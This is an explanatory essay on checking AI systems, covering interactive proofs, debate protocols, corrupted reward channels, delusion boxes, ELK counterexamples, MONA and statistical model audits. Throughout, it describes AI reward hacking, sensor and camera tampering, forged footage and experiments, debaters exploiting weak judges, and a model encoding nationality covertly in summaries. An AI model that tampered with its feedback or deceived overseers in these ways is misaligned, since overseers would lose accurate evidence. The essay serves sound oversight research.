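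Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs cover exactly the questions in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE), which include the game in which a guard and a burglar take turns setting switches. These proofs protect the verifier even against a liar with unlimited computing power, but an honest prover may not be able to do its part in a reasonable time. To send the first line for 100 switches, a prover using the general method has to add up *g* over all 10³⁰ settings. An AI system might correctly determine from a cut wire that the door stays locked, and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions.

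Later work also limits how much work the honest prover must do. Chen and colleagues restate a theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum about computations that a circuit with a regular layout can carry out. The honest prover's time is polynomial in the circuit's size, while the verifier's time depends mainly on the input's length and the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in order. If the computation is wide and shallow, someone with a laptop can check a data centre's work, but the verifier needs an exact description of the computation.

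### Two helpers who disagree

People often want help with tasks that have no such description. Whether a contract is well drafted depends on what a lawyer would think of each clause, and nobody can write a lawyer's judgment as a formula. Theorists call the lawyer in this case an *oracle*, a source of answers that we can question but whose workings we can't see. Sum-check relied on setting a switch to 10, but a clause can only be present or absent, so a lawyer can't give an opinion for a value of 10.

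When a computation may consult an oracle, IP = PSPACE can fail. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) also proved, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, that no short proof, interactive or not, can cover computations that query a random oracle. This holds even if the proof only has to resist liars with limited computing power. The difficulty, as Chen and colleagues explain it, is that if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

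In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, which is one too many. She has to split the claim in two, so she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob disputes the second part. Alice splits that into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99. After Bob disputes five more parts, she is left defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge has checked a few additions and now only has to test whether 91 is prime, which it isn't, because it equals 7 × 13. For all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 100 splits would be enough.

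Debate reaches PSPACE because it has the same structure as the guard and burglar's game. Alice wins if she can make an opening statement, then answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts. Every PSPACE question can take this form, and Irving and colleagues conclude that a judge limited to polynomial-time work can decide any of them if both debaters play optimally. The judge only faces meaningful questions, so the result still holds when the judge consults an oracle.

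A judge needn't read much of the debate, either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits for the step's location and 3 more for its result and two inputs, or 33 bits in total for a billion steps.

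This assumes that Bob can find Alice's mistake. The original proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people over physics questions. They had closed many loopholes, such as evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through. But dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

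Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice still claims it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, and nobody has published a fast method for that. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again. A 2,048-bit number takes about 1,000 splits, so Bob will almost certainly guess wrong at least once. The judge then checks Alice's final claim, that some particular number isn't a factor, and finds that it is true.

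Sum-check doesn't have this weakness. One wrong count changes the line at almost every point, so a random question will almost certainly expose the error, whereas a flaw in an argument written in English can stay in one place.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate by itself, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that sort. The physics arguments worried them more. To make such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for it, shows that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, a dishonest debater has plausible false claims to build on but doesn't know which ones are false.

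The judge can't just reject long arguments whose steps all have to be right, because honest arguments often look like that too. An expert may reach a correct answer quickly through concepts and intuitions that a layperson lacks, then need a long chain of steps to justify it. A dishonest opponent can reply that there must be a flaw somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge sees a complicated chain of steps, an objector who can't identify an error, and a sample step that checks out.

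Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal a flaw in it if it were wrong. The argument must be short enough for those checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. This reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can make random choices.

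### Repairs, and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one repair, which is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can go through it in about the time it took to write, and the judge examines the step Bob disputes. For an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater does work proportional to *T* log *T* and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

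The repair needs an argument of polynomial length that people could have verified by reading all of it, and debaters that can accurately predict human judgement on any question that comes up. When human answers vary, changing the chance of a "yes" by at most δ on every question must also change the chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" by at most *K*δ, where *K* stays fixed as the argument gets longer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice claims that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a certain study, Bob objects, and human raters settle that one point.

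A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. The number grows with *K*², and the published protocol draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* = 150*K*. Even for *K* = 1, that is about 20 million judgements.

The argument may also be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation that is short for an AI system may become infeasibly long when written in a form people can judge. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims and exploring only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

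*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into *q* subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach a question people can answer. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, if she got the direction right. If she has hidden one false subclaim among *q* and doesn't know where it is, Bob can give each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice can't estimate any better herself, so she earns very little.

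For an honest Alice to win, two conditions must hold on nearly all questions. First, some single strategy within her abilities must answer the original question and every subquestion correctly. Second, the argument must be *ρ-stable*. This means that at each split, if every subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. (An earlier version of the theorem defined stability differently and was wrong. Three of the present authors found the error and fixed it.)

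For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a chance ε of being wrong, the majority verdict changes with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to that same amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. He needs more computation than she does, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*), so *q* has to stay small. This second guarantee doesn't require stability. The protocol may reject a true argument if it is unstable, but Alice can't gain from obfuscation. The guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a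 particular debate.

How much this helps depends on ρ. Suppose there are eight subclaims at each of ten levels. Choosing subclaims at random would reach a single hidden flaw about once in a billion debates. With ρ = 4, training gets a useful signal after about a million debates. But if a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, small doubts add up and ρ equals *q*, so the advantage over random choice disappears. This happens with mathematical proofs and with the claim that no step of a plan lets a burglar in.

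Chen and colleagues return to a single prover and assume that a small fraction of wrong oracle answers would not change the result. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers, using a short cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later changes. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result when run on that list, and the verifier asks the oracle a random sample of the questions. If a false result requires at least 1 percent of the answers to be wrong, 300 checks will find a wrong answer about 95 percent of the time. This version is secure only against dishonest provers limited to polynomial time, which is a reasonable assumption about an AI system.

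It is reasonable to require that a conclusion not depend on a few human opinions, since these are unreliable. That requirement suits a scientific literature review much better than a security plan.

### What happens with real models and judges

A theorem about optimal play shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the truth, while cooperating ones make only a few mistakes. Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm. In some cases, a learner with a perfect judge makes *d* mistakes, but if the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner makes on the order of *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus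 a smaller term. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often real debates behave this way.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge grade a stronger model's answers, compared with *consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own answer unopposed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The last column gives the change in a score that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

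| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
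| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore supports using an independent critic, but not the back-and-forth that the complexity results depend on. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

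*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human and AI judges. The human experiments had 507 participants, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges chose the true one of two statements 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

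So debate helped people, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

Debate is riskier when used for training, because the debaters then learn whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

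Other researchers train a prover and a verifier together. In the earliest version, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that a pair can reach a stable solution of this game without forming a valid proof system, or form one without reaching a stable solution. They instead let the verifier question the prover over several rounds, which extends the class of problems it can in theory check from NP to PSPACE. They also consider training the verifier for the worst case rather than the average case, which matters when a prover searches for the verifier's weak spots.

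Training a model to give checkable solutions can also make it less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games (2026)* avoids this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form the verifier can check.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model, the verifier, questions another, the prover, over many rounds. The questions only help if the verifier can recognise errors, which an off-the-shelf language model may not be able to do. The strong results came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

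### The step at the bottom

However long the exchange, the verifier eventually checks something itself. In sum-check it checked the value of *g* at 10, 4 and 2, and in the debate about primes it checked whether 91 is prime, neither of which the prover can change.

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the oracle stand for human judgement, search results, or observations from cameras and sensors. Their theorem defines correctness by the oracle's answers, and they leave open what happens when some of those answers are wrong. Irving and colleagues likewise note that debate works only if debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal. In their experiment, every revealed pixel showed what was really in the image. Debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who saw nothing else, and the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

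The robustness that Chen and colleagues assume doesn't remove this requirement. It deals with false entries in the prover's list, which the verifier catches by asking the oracle. If the oracle is a camera with a photograph in front of it, a false entry will match. (Protocols for claims about unknown distributions similarly assume that the verifier's own samples are genuine.)

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the diamond is in the vault. Alice narrows the dispute to one frame of the footage, and the judge sees a diamond in it. Bob replies that somebody fixed a photograph to the lens. He may win if he can show when this happened in the machinery's log. But the log is another reading, and a plan that could forge the footage may also have altered the log. If every reading the judge can check is the same as it would be with the diamond in place, Bob has no evidence to show the judge, who decides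 for Alice even if the diamond is gone.

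## Why can calculation alone not show that a measurement is honest?

A complete wiring diagram has enough information to work out whether the vault's door stays locked, even if the calculation would take too long. But no amount of analysis can determine from perfectly forged footage whether the diamond is there.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this observation into a theorem. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. In their model, the robot is always in one of a number of *states*, such as being in the shower or in the kitchen. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which is how good it really is for the robot to be there. The robot sees only an observed reward, *R̂*(*s*), and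 a *corruption function* *C* connects the two:

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

*C* leaves the number unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works, but turns every number into 1 in the shower. The model applies regardless of why the two rewards differ, so it covers broken sensors, deliberate tampering and even the CoastRunners boat, if the true reward is what the designers wanted.

An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows from the start which world it is in. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

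### Every world has a mirror image

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. According to the theorem, if any true rewards and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs any world with a mirror image in which each true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r*. In the mirror world, the corruption function first flips the number back, then does whatever it did before. The readings are the same in both worlds because *C*ₛ(1 − (1 − *R*(*s*))) equals *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)). Since the robot sees the same things in both, it behaves the same way.

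Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between baking cakes in the kitchen and standing in the shower, and each step gives a reading of 1 in either place. In one world, cakes are worth 1, the shower is worth 0, and the shower's reading is false. In the other, the shower is worth 1, cakes are worth 0, and the kitchen's reading is false. A robot that bakes for 70 steps misses 30 units of reward in the first world and 70 in the second. However it divides its time, the two losses add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A robot that tosses a coin at every step loses 50 on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

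The general argument has the same form. Suppose that over *t* steps in some world the best policy earns *M*, the worst earns *m*, and ours earns *G*, so we lose *M* − *G*. In the mirror world we earn *t* − *G* and the best policy earns *t* − *m*, so we lose *G* − *m*. The two losses add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing the world where *M* − *m* is largest completes the proof.

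This argument holds however the robot works out what to do, because a policy can be any rule, even one no computer could follow. Only new information would help here, although a better algorithm or a second prover might help with a problem that is hard to compute.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the robot sees and what is true. The sensor readings alone can't rule out a world in which people want their robot to stand in the shower. Most of us would dismiss that world because of what we already know about people and robots. Anyone who trusts a measurement has to rely on similar knowledge from outside it.

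*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) uses a small game to show that a single trusted observation may be enough to tell whether a measurement is honest. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started lying. Playing more rounds can't show which happened. But under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so one independent record of what a later round paid shows whether the scorekeeper is lying.

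Nik Khah then gave language models that record and asked for a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed. It made no such mistakes when the prompt stated the answer, so it had understood the question. The models were older and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so the error rate is weak evidence about current systems. But it does show that a verifier can have enough information to settle a question and still fail to use it properly.

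### Knowing that some readings are false

The theorem allows anything to be corrupt, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose instead that a house has ten rooms and the robot knows that at most two have faulty sensors. It can walk to any room and stay there for any length of time. It also knows that good rooms are common, and it tries to maximise true reward, using the readings only as evidence.

Everitt and colleagues prove that such a robot can still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose the ten rooms read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the robot settles in the room that reads 1. In one of the worlds it considers possible, that room is really worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two sensors are wrong in that world, and the readings are the same as if none were. The robot gets 0.9 less than it could at every step, forever. With *n* rooms, the shortfall is 1 − 1/*n*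 per step.

Distrusting perfect scores doesn't solve the problem. If the robot settles in the room that reads 0.9 instead, that room is worth 0.1 in another possible world.

This is again a worst case. A robot with accurate beliefs about which faults are likely will do as well on average as its readings allow, but that average is reassuring only if faults are scattered at random. In the shower and the boat race, the agent is drawn to the false readings because it looks for high readings and these are falsely high. Searching for good-looking footage puts forgeries in front of the judges in the same way.

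The robot learns about a room's reward only while it is in that room, so if the shower's reading is too high, no reading from another room will reveal the error.

### Checking the shower from the kitchen

With *decoupled feedback*, a robot can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, it can ask someone in the kitchen whether the shower is a good place for a robot. A faulty sensor in the shower can then distort what the robot learns there, but not what it learns elsewhere.

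Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states. Each is worth either 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. Below, (0, 1) means that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

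The robot knows that at most one state can give false information. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both false. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states had given false information, so the answer must be (0, 1).

In general, suppose at most *q* states are corrupt. The robot can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. The second option works by majority vote: at most *q* of the reports are false, so more than *q* are true, and the true ones all agree. (The two states in the example were enough only because their reports matched. If they had differed, the robot would have needed a third to find out which was wrong.)

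When this condition holds, the robot that did so badly in the ten rooms does well, and its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof guarantees only that it learns the rewards in a finite time, and the bound grows exponentially with how long it takes to get from one state to another. (How many observations it takes to check a statistical claim is a separate matter.)

Some ways of teaching an agent fit the condition better than others. A supervisor can carefully evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the lab, and stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent mostly learns about places it can reach from where it is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent misperceives what a person does in a single state, concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays.

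### Choosing at random from the best readings

When the agent can't get decoupled feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest using Jessica Taylor's method, *quantilisation*. The agent chooses at random among all the states whose readings are above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest reading.

Imagine 1,000 rooms with one faulty sensor, and true rewards spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. A robot that always chooses the highest reading may end up in the one bad room. If it sets the threshold at about 0.97, at least 32 rooms qualify. At most one of them is bad, so the robot loses no more than about 0.06 per step on average. In general, for *n* rooms and the best choice of threshold, the loss is at most

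1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

If 100 of the 1,000 sensors are faulty, this comes to 0.53, which is not much of a guarantee.

The paper's simulations also show that a quantilising agent's performance depends heavily on the number of good options. On a small grid, one tile gave a reading of 1 but was worth nothing, while the good tiles were worth 0.9 each. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the worthless tile. With four good tiles, a quantilising agent earned a true reward of 0.77 per step on average, though this varied widely between runs. With only one good tile and the same threshold, it earned 0.05.

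Choosing among plans is harder than choosing among rooms, because if there are 1,000 ways to reach the shower, an agent that samples from the best-scoring plans will probably end up there. The paper's general method avoids this by sampling plans that collect their rewards in different places, but it requires evaluating every possible policy, and the authors say it isn't practical. Randomness also offers the vault's owner little protection if there are many ways to forge the footage and only a few to guard the diamond.

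### Where does the trusted observation come from?

Decoupled feedback depends on knowing either that some state is safe or that few states are corrupt. The readings can't establish either fact. Everitt and colleagues point out that their impossibility result carries over to decoupled feedback: without further assumptions, the agent can't tell a world in which nothing is corrupt from one in which everything is corrupt in a consistent way. Their example of a safe state is the lab, where the designers have made virtually certain that rewards are accurate. The designers' confidence has to come from knowing how they built the lab and who could have interfered with it. (How to protect sensors physically is a question for engineers.)

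The robot also has to know that it is in the lab. The model assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in, and the paper leaves open what happens if that information can be false too. If it can, a good imitation of the lab could make a corrupt reading look like a safe one.

Relying on a majority is also risky because one cause can corrupt many readings. Suppose the owner installs 21 cameras, each with an independent 10 percent chance of showing a false picture. The chance that most of them are wrong is a little over one in a million. But suppose all 21 send their pictures through one recorder, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody has tampered with it. The chance that most of the pictures are false is then about 1 percent, and adding more cameras makes no difference. The condition about 2*q* still holds mathematically, but *q* counts corrupted viewpoints, and tampering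 with one recorder corrupts all 21.

In the extreme case, everything passes through one corruptible channel. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), call such a channel a *delusion box*. It sits between an agent and the world, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box:

- An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the maximum reward all the time.
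- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes has the box show that the goal has been achieved.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly makes the box produce something predictable.
- An agent that wants to learn as much as possible mostly leaves the box alone, because the box would hide the more complicated world behind it.

For the reward maximiser, we can calculate when this happens. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box earns at least *P*. Not using it earns at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two thirds if *r* is a half. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar result for agents that see only part of their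 surroundings. If rewiring the reward channel guarantees a high enough reward at every later step, the best policy is to rewire it.

A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't deceive itself, but its goal gives it no particular reason to protect the diamond. Decoupled feedback doesn't help against the box, because a message received in the kitchen also passes through it. In the vault, the owner looks through a box that the AI system programs.

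The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes cases in which the owner runs an experiment that the system didn't expect and is still deceived. In one, an AI system has secretly built many tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If the owner breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. Sufficiently good machines could fake the result of almost any experiment.

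Less exotic versions have the same effect. The system may look for new sensors and tamper with each one it finds, including whatever the owner uses to record the experiment. Or it may interfere with the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that the owner sees something different from what happens. A system that corrupts its own sensors could still get the information it needs by building others, or by hiding that information in the details of a harmless-looking video.

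If the owner asks a second AI system to design a revealing experiment, the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing evidence of a fault that wasn't there. The owner could try to allow for this by counting steps, assuming that exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering afresh. But the Alignment Research Center imagines a system for which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes only 10 steps, but exposing 3,100 takes 300. That is more than the 200 needed to create a new fault from nothing, so a very heavily tampered vault can look safer than an untouched one.

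The Alignment Research Center claims only that such cases are possible, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. An army of tiny machines would require far greater abilities than putting a photograph in front of a lens. The cases also depend on people noticing nothing suspicious about the actions that set up the deception. Even so, because such cases are possible, no one can promise in general that enough sensors and experiments will eventually expose a fake.

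### Making tampering unprofitable

Even if nobody can be sure that a measurement is honest, developers can try to train systems in a way that doesn't reward corrupting it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) observes that standard reinforcement learning makes a *secure feedback assumption*, which is that the agent can't influence the channel that carries its reward. The researchers built a simulated world without this protection, where the reward is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

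*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used that world to test a method in which a supervisor scores possible actions by their long-term consequences. At each step the agent picks two actions independently. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

Suppose the supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If the agent is scored on the action it takes, tampering earns 10 and honest work earns 1. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask the supervisor about independently of the action it takes, and it tampers on a fifth of its steps. The extra 10 then arrives on a fifth of the questions, whatever they are about, which adds 2 on average to both kinds of question. Questions about honest work average 3 and questions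 about tampering average 2, so training favours honest work.

In the experiment, the agent had to collect apples and unlock a door to reach a larger one.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

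The last row suggests that an agent with no reason to disturb the blocks still does so at a rate of about 6 percent. The agent trained with decoupled approval therefore seems to have had no incentive left to tamper. But each result averages only two training runs. The method also assumes that approval is accurate, and the supervisor here was a network that had learned from the true rewards through a secure channel.

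The guarantee also holds only if tampering raises every score by the same amount, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action raises the supervisor's opinion of that specific action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded by the assistant is good. The researchers suspect that the method can still work if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, but they don't prove it.

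*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses tampering that takes several steps. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing for a later deception, unless the overseer judges the preparation itself useful.

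One test in the MONA paper resembles the vault. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, collecting the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box and stops.

The forecast must not depend on what actually happens, because the model could then manipulate the outcome again. In another test, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality before a decision was made. When its approval was based on the result of running a fixed copy of the decision-maker, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

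A forecast made without looking at the outcome has to be good enough to teach the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera test with learned ones. Data released with the original work showed reward hacking in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and none with perfect forecasts. The best learned forecasts also produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect forecasts. Heath's agents trained for at most a few thousand steps, against about a million in the original, so they may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat at it.

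Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step tampering, and that it has a drawback even when it works. MONA rewards only steps whose value people can foresee, so it would rarely teach an agent to find a move like one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Experts first took that move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have rejected it.

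## How many observations of one's own does checking require?

Even when a verifier can make trusted observations, each one may be expensive. Suppose a company claims that its AI coding assistant fixes 90 percent of the bugs its customers report. An auditor can collect new bug reports, run the assistant on them and pay engineers to judge the results. The company could do the same work more cheaply and on a larger scale, but it wants a good result and may lie. How much of the work can the auditor safely leave to the company?

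Chiesa and Gur were the first to study this kind of question in a general form, in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (2017). They consider a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to each of *k* possible items. The verifier can draw independent samples from it, while the prover knows every probability. The prover claims that the distribution has some property, such as making all *k* items equally likely. If the claim is true, the verifier must accept an honest prover's case at least two thirds of the time. If the distribution is far from every distribution with the property, the verifier must accept at most a third of the time, whatever the prover does. Repeating the procedure lowers both error rates. The main aim is to minimize the number of samples the verifier draws.

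We measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of items. For example, if one distribution is uniform over a million items and another is uniform over half of them, the first produces an item from that half with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, so their distance is 0.5.

### Checking a claimed success rate

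In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) apply this approach to testing AI models. They count drawing an input, such as a fresh bug report, separately from evaluating the model on it, which may take an expert's judgement.

The auditor first decides how accurate the company's claim must be. Say that the auditor should accept if the true success rate is within 1 percentage point of 90 percent, and reject if it is more than 3 points away. Between those limits, either verdict will do. The gap between the limits is *g*, here 0.02. Ignoring constant factors, a simple spot-checking protocol works like this:

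1. The company commits to one version of the assistant.
2. The auditor draws 2,500 fresh bug reports and sends them to the company.
3. The company runs the assistant on all of them, judges every result and returns 2,500 verdicts.
4. The auditor rejects the claim if the share of successes isn't close enough to 90 percent.
5. Otherwise, the auditor picks 50 of the reports at random, evaluates the assistant on those, and rejects the claim if any verdict differs from the company's.

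The company has to give all its verdicts before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Suppose the assistant really fixes just under 87 percent of bugs, and the auditor accepts averages as low as 89 percent. Leaving aside chance variation in the sample, the company has to falsify at least 2 percent of its verdicts, or 50 of the 2,500. Each check has a 2 percent chance of finding a false one, so the auditor catches the company 64 percent of the time with 50 checks and 95 percent of the time with 150.

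In general, the auditor needs about 1/*g* evaluations. Without the company's help, it would need about 1/*g*², which here means evaluating all 2,500 reports itself. If an engineer takes an hour over each report, the help saves more than 2,300 hours, even with 150 checks.

But the auditor still has to collect 2,500 reports. If the true rate is 90 percent, the share of successes among 50 reports will typically be off by about 4 points due to chance, which is too much to tell 90 percent from 87. With 2,500 reports, the typical error falls to 0.6 points.

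The company can't make up for a small sample. Couteau and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds, in which the true rates might be 89 and 85 percent. In the second world, a dishonest company can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first. Its messages then give the auditor no clue about which world this is. The auditor can rely only on its own sample, which has to contain on the order of 1/*g*² reports, however many messages the two sides exchange and however many evaluations the auditor makes. (Constant factors matter in practice. For this gap, the protocol that the paper analyses in detail draws about 50,000 samples to keep each kind of error to a third at most.)

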